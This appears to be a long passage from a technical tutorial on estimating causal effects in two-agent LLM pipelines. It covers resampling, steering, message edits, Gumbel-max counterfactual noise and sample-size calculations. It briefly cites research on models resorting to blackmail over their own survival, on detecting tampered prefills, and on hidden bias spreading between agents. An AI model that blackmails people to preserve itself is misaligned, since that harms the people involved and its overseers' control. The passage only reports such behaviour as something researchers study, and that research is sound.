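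This comparison isolates the cause less well than an ordinary intervention because it selects rollouts by what the model wrote afterwards. Rollouts that never mention survival again may differ in other ways, for instance because the model found a harmless solution early. That could create an apparent effect or hide a real one, though hiding the same effect in four models would be a coincidence.

The problem arises for messages whenever the sender keeps writing after the edit. If a researcher removes "This customer has claimed three refunds this month" from the triage report and lets the agent finish it, the agent may still mention the refunds in the last line. Replacing the complete message prevents that, but the payment agent may still find the same fact in the customer's record.

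### Changing what the sender reads

When an approval is too rare to wait for, the researcher can change the triage agent's input to make approval likely. For example, they could add a line to the request saying that the item arrived broken, let the triage agent write its report, and give that report to the payment agent with the original request. This keeps the triage agent's weights, instructions and style fixed. Each usable message again takes about 1/p draws, but p is now the probability of getting one under the changed input, which may be close to 1.

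The report is on-policy for the changed request but not necessarily for the original. It might say "approved because the item arrived broken" when the customer never mentioned any damage. A payment agent that reads both the report and the original request could notice the contradiction, so the researcher has to find a change that affects the verdict without making the report contradict the original request.

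Macar and colleagues did something similar inside one model, in an experiment they call transplant resampling. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." With 100 answers per condition, they found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. Then they proceeded as follows:

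1. Cut the trace after its first sentence.
2. Put that text after the same question, without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and record its answers.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. Text that never mentioned the hint could therefore bias a model that had never seen the hint. Traces written with a hint also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint affected how readily the model reconsidered as well as what it argued.

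The hint's share of this rise is less certain. The researchers chose traces that had reached the hinted answer, and a trace that reaches B will tend to lead another run to B, even if it was written without the hint. Its last sentences may even state the answer. Transplanting random traces written with and without the hint, then comparing the resulting answers, would give the hint's average effect through the text.

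### Patching or steering the sender

A researcher with access to the sender's weights can leave its input unchanged and intervene on its activations while it writes. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use this to produce texts for experiments on readers. They rely on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a hostile tone. To steer the model, they increase one feature's value z in proportion to the size of the activation a:

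z′ = z + α · |a|

They convert the result back into an activation, add back whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and let the model continue. A larger α means stronger steering. They generated 607,500 texts from 300 source texts in each of three datasets, using three language models and 25 steering strengths.

They tested the steering by measuring how strongly the feature was present in the finished text and having another model rate the text's coherence from 0 to 3. As α rose, some features became steadily stronger, some jumped suddenly, and others barely responded. Features in the middle layers generally gave the best combination of control and coherence, but they still found steering "rarely surgical". Ravfogel and colleagues generated texts from altered and unaltered models with the same random draws, and similarly found that steering and knowledge editing often changed the meaning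 in unintended ways.

Steered texts have the bundling problem too. To adjust for their other features, Feldman and colleagues summarize each text as an embedding vector. But a good embedding also contains the steered feature and can nearly always be used to tell which group a text belongs to. This breaks the overlap requirement, so they remove the part of each embedding dimension that the treatment predicts and adjust for the rest. The remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the difference in other features that remains after the adjustment and L is how sharply the outcome responds to those features. With L = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimated payment effect could be off by up to 0.1.

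In simulations with a true average effect of 5, this greatly reduced the error compared with adjusting for the full embedding. But the simulated outcomes came from the same treated embeddings that the method adjusts for, which favors the method. No person or receiving model read the texts to produce an outcome.

### Editing the message

The researcher can edit the message by changing "not allowed" to "allowed" and leaving every other word alone. This takes almost no effort and needs no access to the sender, and the payment agent's two prompts differ only where the researcher intended. But the edited message, "Refund allowed: the request came after the 30-day limit", gives a reason to refuse the refund, so the triage agent would be unlikely to write it. If the researcher also changes the reason to fit the new verdict, the prompts differ in both the verdict and the reason.

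A language model can make the text coherent again, but it may also alter the tone or grammar. *RATE* (2024) exposes such changes by having a model rewrite a text to change one attribute and then rewrite it again to change that attribute back. A reward model, which rates responses, scored the twice-rewritten texts differently from the originals, so the rewriting had changed other things too. In the refund pipeline, a researcher could have a model rewrite a refusal as an approval, then rewrite that approval as a refusal, and compare the two rewrites. Both would carry some of the rewriter's habits.

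*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) considers both rewriting a text and choosing among texts that people wrote, such as one-star and five-star reviews. In a pipeline, the equivalent of choosing is to take an approval and a refusal from logged runs on the same request. This amounts to resampling, except that the samples have already been drawn.

| Construction | Held fixed | Cost per usable message | What else may change |
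|---|---|---|---|
| Resample and keep | Sender and its input | About 1/p runs | Whatever tends to accompany the property |
| Change the input | Sender's weights and instructions | Fewer runs if the new input raises p | Details taken from the new input |
| Patch or steer | Sender's input | Often few runs, after a search for the right intervention | Related features, fluency |
| Edit | The unedited words | One edit | Style, coherence |

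### Testing whether a message is plausible

With access to the sender's token probabilities, a researcher can calculate how likely the sender was to write the replacement. The log-probability of a message is the sum over its tokens, given the sender's original input:

log p(m | input) = sum over i of log p(token i | input, earlier tokens)

A replacement's total log-probability is useful mainly in comparison with the totals of other messages that the sender wrote for the same request, preferably of similar length. Even ordinary messages are improbable. If they average −0.4 per token, a 50-token message has a log-probability of −20, or a probability of about two in a billion. A replacement that scores below 199 of 200 ordinary messages is suspicious.

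An average score can hide one very unlikely token. If 49 tokens score −0.4 each and one scores −12, the average is only −0.63, so the least likely token needs a separate check. The sampling settings also limit what the sender could have written. Macar and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A sender with that setting can never write a token outside this set, even if the model gives it some probability.

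The receiver's behavior can also suggest that a replacement is unlike the sender's writing. The receiver might hesitate more, reason longer or ask for clarification more often than it does after the sender's ordinary messages. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, one model responded, "Wait, actually, that's correct," and explained why. Since the step was correct, the unfamiliar text itself may have prompted the check.

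Some signs that the sender didn't write a message don't appear in the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more next tokens. Five models each had lower entropy on their own answers than on any other model's answers to the same prompts. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models with around 70 billion parameters and roughly zero at 2 billion. This is partly because a token that is more surprising than the model expected makes the model less certain about the next one. A researcher could therefore compare the payment agent's entropy after a replacement with its entropy after ordinary triage reports.

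A receiver may notice that a message has been replaced without objecting to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' own turns and tested whether the models could tell they hadn't written it. When the researchers altered Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning to argue against its usual preferences, the model identified the tampering with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, where chance is 50%, and returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. Across models and types of tampering, detecting inserted text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected resistance. When the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned the inserted text.

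Resistance can therefore be a response to content, and a message swap should measure that response. To separate the effect of content from the effect of the insertion itself, Wang and colleagues also inserted text that supported the model's usual preference. A researcher swapping messages can similarly make a replacement refusal in the same way as the replacement approval. If the payment agent asks for clarification equally often after both, the way they were made is a likely cause. The raw prompts also need checking, because in one of the experiments the software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models attributed those messages to themselves.

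### A typical message can still be a different message

Passing these tests shows that the sender could have written the replacement, but not that the replacement is close to the original. Suppose the original says "Refund not allowed: the request came after the 30-day limit." Another sample says "Refund allowed: the item arrived broken and the customer has been with us for ten years." Its log-probability may be typical, but it changes the verdict and the reason and adds a description of the customer. The one-word edit, which deletes "not", is much closer to the original, but its log-probability is low because it contradicts itself.

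One compromise is to keep only resampled messages that share most of the original's content, but this requires more sampling. If 20% of messages approve the refund and 3% of those also mention the 30-day limit, 0.6% of messages qualify, so each usable message takes about 167 samples. Reusing the sender's random draws also helps keep the two texts close, but the result then applies to one particular run.

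### From one model to two

Thought Branches and most of the other experiments on edited reasoning used a single model to write the original text and read the replacement. Applying their results to the refund pipeline assumes that text that is odd for the triage agent is also odd for the payment agent. But the payment agent may have no information about how triage reports usually sound, so a handwritten one might not be odd for it. And if the two agents run on different models, the results of Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that even a genuine report will be somewhat unfamiliar to the payment agent.

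It also assumes that the position of the text doesn't matter. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the model's own unfinished reasoning, whereas a triage report arrives as a complete text from another source. Chen and colleagues' experiments with relabeled claims suggest that this difference can matter a great deal.

How a receiver uses the text depends on the receiver and the task. Von Recum and colleagues edited one model's reasoning and had another model continue it. A strong model, QwQ-32B, recovered on 97% to 99% of problems no matter which of three models had written the reasoning, while the weakest model recovered on 65% to 68%. *CoT-X* (2025), however, found that reasoning transferred better within a model family than across families. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found that models often rejected correct guidance from another model, even when it contained the answer. Keeping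 the opening paragraph, which restated the problem, helped models considerably in recovering from a misleading detour. A replacement report might therefore fail simply because it omits the line identifying the request it is about.

Whether the receiver can reason before responding also affects which part of a message matters. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning on competition math problems. When the receiver had to respond at once, 94.5% of first correct responses came only after the text contained the answer, whereas 88.1% came before that point when it could continue reasoning. A payment agent that must act immediately may therefore respond mainly to the verdict, while one that reasons first may make more use of the reasons given for it.

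There is some evidence that a hidden bias can pass between agents, as it did between runs in the transplant experiment. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent toward a concept by adding tokens to its prompt that were unrelated in meaning to that concept. The bias weakened as it spread through a network of six agents, but it didn't disappear. This supports the idea that ordinary-looking messages can carry the effects of a sender's input, but it doesn't show whether receivers respond differently to on-policy and off-policy messages. To test that, a researcher could give the same payment agent resampled, steered and handwritten approvals for the same requests, with matching reasons, and compare the payment rates.

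## What would the sender have written in this same run?

On Tuesday, the triage agent wrote "refund not allowed". To find out whether the patch would have changed that message, a researcher has to keep the original random draw, as with the counterfactual about Tuesday's payment. That requires a model of how the draw determined the message. If the researcher only applied the patch and ran the agent again on the same request, the agent would make a new draw, and the message could change even if the patch did nothing.

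### Separating the draw from the calculation

Sampling a token is equivalent to holding a contest. Every token v gets a score, which is its logit ℓ(v) plus a random number g(v), and the highest score wins:

chosen token = the v with the largest ℓ(v) + g(v)

The noise values g are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which a value falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). With this noise, each token gets the highest score with exactly its softmax probability. To see why, note that g can be written as −log E, where E is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with rate 1. The score ℓ + g then equals −log(E/exp(ℓ)), so the token with the highest score is the one with the smallest E/exp(ℓ). This quantity is also an exponential waiting time, with rate exp(ℓ). The probability that a token has the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the tokens'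 rates, which is the softmax formula.

In this Gumbel-max construction, all the randomness is in g, so a researcher can hold g fixed, change the logits with a patch, and see whether the sampled token changes.

A researcher who controls the sampling software can easily keep the noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at each token and recreate the noise from it later. Restarting from the same seed is not enough when the model resumes partway through a text, because the random draws would land on the wrong tokens.

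For a message that is already in the logs, the noise is usually lost. Ravfogel and colleagues infer what it could have been:

1. Calculate the sender's logits at each position of the observed message.
2. Draw a score for the token that the sender chose, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log(sum over v of exp(ℓ(v))).
3. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning score.
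4. Subtract each token's logit from its score. What remains is noise that would have produced the observed message.
5. Apply the intervention and generate the message again, adding this noise at each position. If the new message is longer than the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

Many different noise values fit the same message, so the researcher repeats the procedure to see how often the message changes.

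### Tuesday's message

Suppose again that the triage agent makes a single choice between two messages. The logarithms of their probabilities can serve as logits, and the shift in step 2 is then zero. One pass through the procedure might go like this:

| | "Refund allowed" | "Refund not allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit without the patch | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Score drawn in steps 2 and 3 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
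| Noise (score minus logit) | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Logit with the patch | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| New score | 0.60 | −0.40 |

With this noise, the patch would have changed the message. Over many passes, it does so half the time. With two possible messages, only the difference between the two noise values matters, which a single number u between 0 and 1 can represent. The agent writes "refund allowed" when u is below 0.2 without the patch and below 0.6 with it. Since it wrote "refund not allowed" on Tuesday, u was at least 0.2, which has probability 0.8. The message stays the same under the patch if u is at least 0.6, which has probability 0.4. Given Tuesday's message, the probability that it stays the same is therefore 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, whereas a fresh run with the patch gives "refund not allowed" with probability 0.4.

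If the agent had written "refund allowed" on Tuesday, u would have been below 0.2, and the patched agent would certainly have written the same message. A fresh run of the patched agent would produce that message only 60% of the time. Averaged over all the possible runs on Tuesday, the patched agent writes "refund not allowed" with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which matches its rate in fresh runs.

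### Counterfactual stability

The certainty in the second case comes from a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sender chose token t under probabilities p, and an intervention changes them to p′. The counterfactual token cannot be some other token s if

p′(t)/p(t) ≥ p′(s)/p(s)

The outcome switches from t to s only if the intervention multiplies the probability of s by a larger factor than the probability of t. The patch triples the probability of "refund allowed" and halves the probability of "refund not allowed", so it can't turn an approval into a refusal.

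Gumbel-max always satisfies this condition. In the original run, token t's logit plus its noise exceeded the same sum for s. The noise is unchanged and the intervention did not lower t's logit relative to s's, so t's sum is still higher.

The more familiar method, with shares of the interval from 0 to 1, can violate it. Suppose the triage agent has a third option, asking for a receipt:

| | Ask for a receipt | Refund allowed | Refund not allowed |
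|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| With the patch | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This patch doubles the probability of "refund allowed", the largest increase of the three. With shares in the order of the table, "refund allowed" occupies 0.5 to 0.8 before the patch and 0.1 to 0.7 after it. A draw of 0.75 therefore gives an approval without the patch and a refusal with it. The patch causes this switch in a third of the runs that ended in approval, but would never cause it if "refund allowed" came first in the order. Ravfogel and colleagues object to using this method for counterfactuals mainly because the order of tokens in a vocabulary is arbitrary.

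The common top-p and top-k sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, and a patch can change which ones. Chatzi and colleagues note that Gumbel-max no longer guarantees stability when that happens.

### The same probabilities with other noise

As with the two rules for the payment agent, output rates can't show which model of the triage agent's noise is right. These three all fit its rates with and without the patch:

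| How the two runs are related | Chance that "not allowed" stays | Chance that "allowed" stays |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Independent draws | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Same draw, shares reversed after the patch | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the agent writes "refund allowed" when u is below 0.2 without the patch, and when u is at least 0.4 with it. A sampler built this way would be odd, but it fits the probabilities with and without the patch. *TACC* (2026), a paper on counterfactuals for categories, points out that infinitely many other joint distributions fit too. Statisticians therefore call the counterfactual probability non-identifiable.

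With only two options, stability determines the answer, because every stable model gives the first row. With three or more, stable models can disagree. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an example with three options, in which an intervention removes the observed one and gives the other two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability allows either of the remaining options. Using the new probabilities would be stable, but Gumbel-max, which is also stable, gives 0.35 and 0.65.

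Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In the form they use, each option's total is a fixed value plus independent noise from one common distribution, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens in this way and its probabilities follow the softmax formula, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution. The theorem is sound, but it replaces the assumption of Gumbel noise with the assumption that a language model chooses as Thurstone described, which nothing requires it to do. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they are appealing to precedent, and they mention other stable models that might suit other purposes.

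When the options have a natural order, *TACC* recommends using one shared draw with the options in that order instead of Gumbel-max. Suppose the triage agent can refuse, offer a partial refund or offer a full one, and a patch changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The patch makes the agent more generous overall, but Gumbel-max can turn some partial refunds into refusals because the probability of a partial refund falls by a larger factor than that of a refusal. With the shared draw, no partial refund becomes a refusal.

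### Is a fresh run the right answer after all?

Beckers rejects keeping the noise fixed. Computers generate it with a deterministic program that may take its starting value from the clock. If we took that program literally, what the agent would have written under another prompt could depend on when it ran, which nobody intends when they call a language model random. Beckers therefore treats the draw as true chance, so the original output carries no information about what another prompt would have produced. A fresh run on the other prompt then gives a correct counterfactual, and anyone with access to the model can do one.

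He regards stability as a bias that helps with some tasks and hinders others. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of the same 1,000 outputs under either of two prompts. Stability implies that whatever output it gave under one prompt, it would certainly have given under the other. This makes it harder to find small changes to a prompt that would have led to a different answer.

Beckers's paper covers changes to the prompt and leaves changes inside the model for later work. The same reasoning applied to the patch would give 0.4 instead of 0.5. Beckers makes an exception for an unchanged prompt, where the output stays as it was. This has the awkward consequence that adding a comma that barely affects the probabilities lowers the chance that the triage agent would still have written "refund not allowed" from 1 to about 0.8. With Gumbel-max, the chance would stay close to 1. The two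 approaches disagree about whether the random draw is part of the run that should be held fixed.

### Side effects that become visible

Whichever side is right, keeping the noise is useful because an intervention that does nothing leaves the regenerated text identical to the original, so any difference comes from the intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, then regenerated each continuation from an altered model with inferred noise.

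One alteration was MEMIT, a method that edits a single fact by changing some of a model's weights. The researchers changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL and the koala's home from Australia to New Zealand in another. Few of the Wikipedia sentences were about the Louvre or koalas, but the edit distance was still 10% to 15%, measured as the share of characters or words that must change to turn one text into the other. Steering the models toward honesty or female biographies changed the text more, as did instruction tuning.

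An average of 10% to 15% can hide very uneven changes. For each of the two edits, four of five randomly chosen pairs showed no change in the text. In the remaining pair for the koala edit, a species' location changed from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy.

The researchers also tested 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details often changed with the city. In one case, a Louvre founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. These figures probably understate how well the edit worked. The researchers had selected sentences containing "Paris", so the inferred noise favored that word, and three of their 13 prompts already included it. Fresh samples from the edited model would be a better test of how often it produces "Rome".

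Chatzi and colleagues changed the text instead of the model. They took answers by Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct to 2,000 questions and, twice per answer, replaced one word or word piece and regenerated the rest. The new text was closer to the old text when they reused the original noise than when they used fresh noise, for both models and across sampling settings. In a further test on Llama, sampling with shares of an interval also kept the texts closer than fresh noise did, but not as close as Gumbel-max. These results confirm that stability preserves text, as it is designed to, but they don't show that the preserved text is what the model "would have" written.

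They also had the models invent census records and then changed a person's sex. Most of the men Llama had invented earned the same or less as women, and most of the women earned the same or more as men. The original records alone did not reveal this, because the invented men and women had identical median incomes. Fresh samples after the same change would also reveal an average effect, but the noise model matters for claims about a particular invented person.

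### After the first different word

Reusing the noise preserves text well only until the two versions diverge. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about a captain and got one about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island that fades away and leaves her with nothing. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The second sentence stayed the same, but the stories diverged during the third, and Maeve ended up reunited with her lost love. When they instead deleted "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words of the story changed.

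As under greedy decoding, the changed input can shift every later logit. The sampling noise is also tied to token positions. Suppose the triage agent wrote "Refund not allowed because the item arrived late", with one token per word, and a patch removes "not". The word "allowed" should now come second, but the noise that helped select it is still in third position, where the sentence needs "because". From there on, reusing the noise preserves the message little better than drawing fresh noise, unless the two texts happen to line up again.

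The probability of 0.5 for Tuesday's message therefore assumes that the two versions are identical up to the verdict. If the patch first changes "The refund" to "This refund request", the noise that determined the original verdict is used to sample a different word in the message.

### Turning the noise up and down

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use recovered noise to write improved versions of students' work that still resemble the originals. They infer the noise that would have made a language model write the student's text, then change the prompt to ask for a different score and generate again with

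chosen token = the v with the largest ℓ(v) + β · g(v)

A larger β keeps the new text closer to the student's. Multiplying ordinary Gumbel noise by β is the same as sampling at temperature β. The researchers used values of 0.1 and 0.05, so their model samples quite differently from one at temperature 1. The recovered noise still has an effect at such low values because students often choose words to which the model assigns low probability, and only very large noise could have led the model to choose those words.

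Replaying the noise made the texts more similar but could also interfere with the requested change. For a Llama model trained to follow the scoring rubric, the results were:

| | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: match with requested score | Essays: similarity | Essays: match with requested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without replayed noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| With replayed noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

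Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance, and the match is an agreement score with a maximum of 1. For summaries, the noise made the texts somewhat more similar and barely lowered the match. For essays, it doubled the similarity but lowered the match by a third.

The noise also did little on its own. In a test with an untrained model and β = 1, similarity was 0.612 when the prompt included the student's text and 0.331 when it didn't. The noise can make the model choose the original word over a similarly likely one, but only if the model already gives the original word a reasonable probability.

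The method has two limitations for causal tracing. McNichols and colleagues point out that a language model is only a stand-in for the student, so the result is a counterfactual about the stand-in. The same would apply to a researcher who used an open model to infer a closed model's noise. McNichols and colleagues also simplify the inference, so that it always reproduces the observed text but samples the noise in the wrong proportions. On Tuesday's message, with β = 1, their shortcut would keep "refund not allowed" about 63% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters for teaching, but it would bias an estimate of what the patch would have done.

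### The same words or the same meaning

Keeping the noise attached to each token makes a model more likely to repeat the same words, even when they mean something different in the new context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an adventure game. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. Keeping the noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, although its choice to hide from the bear suggests that it would have been cautious with the lion too.

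They therefore classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and infer the noise behind the choice of meaning instead of the noise behind the tokens. They use that noise to work out which meaning the agent would have chosen in the new situation, then sample an action that fits it. This requires many samples from the model but no other access to it.

They tested the method on 250 biographies by GPT2-XL, steered from male toward female. With token noise, the most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases, compared with 4% for their method. But they had set profession as the meaning to preserve. If steering does push the model toward other professions, as Ravfogel and colleagues report, then a method that holds profession steady hides that side effect. The choice of what to preserve is a convention, as is the choice of noise.

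### Each agent has its own noise

Using the triage agent's noise for both agents can't always show whether the payment agent would have paid on Tuesday. Gumbel-max needs a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position. If the payment agent's tokenizer splits "allowed" into two tokens, the triage agent's value for the whole word matches neither of them. Pona and colleagues encountered the same problem when a new game situation offered more options than the original one. The extra options had no noise values, so they used zeros for their comparison.

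Even if the two agents had identical vocabularies, the triage agent's noise would contain no information about Tuesday's payment, because the payment agent made its own random draws. The researcher has to infer each agent's noise from that agent's logits and the exact tokens it sampled, which a text log may not preserve.

On Tuesday, the triage agent wrote "refund not allowed" and the payment agent didn't pay. How likely a payment would have been with the patch depends on what stays fixed:

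| Kept from Tuesday | Probability of payment with the patch |
|---|---|
| Neither agent's noise | 0.58 |
| The triage agent's noise | 0.50 |
| Both agents' noise | 0.44 |

The first figure is the average for fresh runs. In the second row, the message changes half the time, and a fresh payment agent pays with probability 0.9 after a changed message and 0.1 after an unchanged one, so the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1. In the third row, the payment agent refuses again if the message is unchanged. If the message changes, it pays with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, as calculated for Tuesday's run at the start, so the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.89.

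The last figure assumes Gumbel noise in both agents. With the reversed shares, the message would have changed 75% of the time, and under another rule for the payment agent, payment would be certain after a changed message. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.75, and a researcher can report this range without choosing a noise model.

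## How are effects estimated when every run is sampled?

What the patch would have done on Tuesday depends on assumptions about noise that no experiment can check. Its average effect over many runs does not. For a given request, this effect is

E[Y | do(A = a′)] − E[Y | do(A = a)]

where a is the activation's ordinary value and a′ the patched one. In the refund pipeline, it is 0.58 − 0.26 = 0.32. This difference is the estimand, the exact quantity that the researcher wants to estimate.

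If the outcome has more than two values, an average can hide part of the change, and the researcher can compare the whole distributions instead. Macar and colleagues sorted the endings of their blackmail scenario into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and measured the change with the KL divergence. A distance like this is never negative, so chance differences don't cancel out. Suppose the true payment rate is 50% both with and without a patch, and the researcher runs the pipeline 100 times each way. The two observed rates will differ by nearly 6 percentage points on average. Anyone who reports a distance should therefore also measure it between two batches of unpatched runs.

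### What one pair of runs can show

Suppose a researcher runs the refund pipeline once without the patch and once with it. In 46% of such pairs, the outcome is the same both times. In 43%, the payment agent pays only in the patched run. In 11%, it pays only in the unpatched run, so the patch appears to prevent a payment. A single pair therefore has a 57% chance of showing either no effect or the opposite of the true one.

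Longer runs leave even more room for chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. They tested each set-up ten times on all the problems. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

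If a researcher reruns only the failed runs with a patch, some will succeed by chance, and the patch will seem more effective than it is. Of the unpatched runs that ended without a payment, 58% will end in payment when rerun with the patch, but 26% would do so when rerun without it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, controlled for this in a study of messages that correct an agent in the middle of a task. They replayed 1,864 runs up to each step, inserted a message and let the agent finish, which gave about 82,000 continuations. As a control, they continued from the same step without a message. On household tasks, their method for choosing where to intervene raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B from 52.5% to 78.4%. Subtracting the change from rerunning alone left 17.3 of the 25.9 points. The agent's runs were evidently not repeatable, even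 though it ran at temperature zero.

### How many runs an effect needs

For two payment rates p and p′, the number of runs needed in each arm (with and without the patch) is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version for comparing two models on a set of questions.

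| Payment rates | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 26% and 58% | 34 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. The smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. Near a rate of 50%, this is about 44 percentage points with 20 runs per arm and 20 points with 100. Macar and colleagues' 100 rollouts per sentence are therefore enough to find a sentence that decides the outcome, but not one that shifts the outcome's rate by 5 points.

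Setting the temperature to zero changes the effect being estimated. The unpatched triage agent would always refuse the refund and the patched one would always approve it. The payment agent would follow the message every time, so the effect would be 1 instead of 0.32. Patch B from the earlier example raises the payment rate by 0.23 at temperature 1, but it would have no effect at temperature zero because it leaves the greedy message unchanged. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this reason. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, one agent solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, where its scores varied just as much from run to run.

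### More messages or more receiver runs?

A researcher who can afford 1,000 runs of the payment agent might have the triage agent write 1,000 messages and use each one once. If triage reports are expensive, 20 messages with 50 payment runs each may look like a bargain. With M messages and K receiver runs per message, the variance of the average outcome is

between-message variance / M + within-message variance / (M · K)

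The between-message variance measures how much the payment rate differs from one message to another. For the unpatched triage agent, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.1024. The within-message variance comes from the payment agent's own randomness and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after either message. Their sum, 0.1924, is the variance of one complete run.

| Messages × payment runs per message | Standard error |
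|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 0.072 |
| 200 × 5 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.014 |

Running the payment agent more times cannot make up for having few messages. Of 20 messages, an average of four will approve the refund, but two or six could easily do so, however many times the payment agent runs on each one. Treating the 20 × 50 runs as 1,000 independent runs would give a standard error of 0.014, about a fifth of its true value.

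Repeated receiver runs are still worthwhile when messages cost much more than receiver runs. The best number per message is

K = √[(cost of a message / cost of a receiver run) × (within-message variance / between-message variance)]

If a triage report costs 20 times as much as a payment run, K is about 4.

Reading probabilities directly can remove some of the randomness. Miller recommends this for multiple-choice tests where the model answers at once. If the payment agent's decision is a single token, one forward pass gives the probability of 0.9, so the researcher doesn't need to sample the decision. The same applies to the triage agent if its message is just a verdict. The patch then raises the probability of approval by exactly 0.4, and the researcher only has to estimate the payment rates after the two messages. With 500 payment runs after each message, the effect has a standard error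 of 0.008, compared with 0.030 if the researcher split 1,000 full runs between the patched and unpatched pipelines. This method doesn't work when a message can take thousands of forms or when either agent reasons before it decides.

### Using the same random draws in both arms

In coupled sampling, the patched and unpatched runs use the same random draws. If one number between 0 and 1 again represents each agent's draw, the patch changes the triage agent's message in 40% of pairs, and a changed message changes the payment 80% of the time. The two runs therefore end differently in 32% of pairs, and in all of these only the patched run ends in payment, so the misleading 11% of pairs no longer occur.

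| Random draws shared | Variance of the difference in one pair | Pairs for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.436 | 4,360 |
| The payment agent's | 0.346 | 3,456 |
| The triage agent's | 0.334 | 3,336 |
| Both agents' | 0.218 | 2,176 |

Sharing both agents' draws halves the number of runs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, state the general rule:

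variance with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how far the two outcomes rise and fall together when the draws are the same. Here it is 0.109.

They tested the idea by comparing language models, using the Gumbel noise described earlier. When they compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in college computer science, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared noise to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models but was almost zero for very different ones. A patched model and its unpatched original have the same vocabulary and usually similar token probabilities, so they should be well suited to the method unless the patch is drastic.

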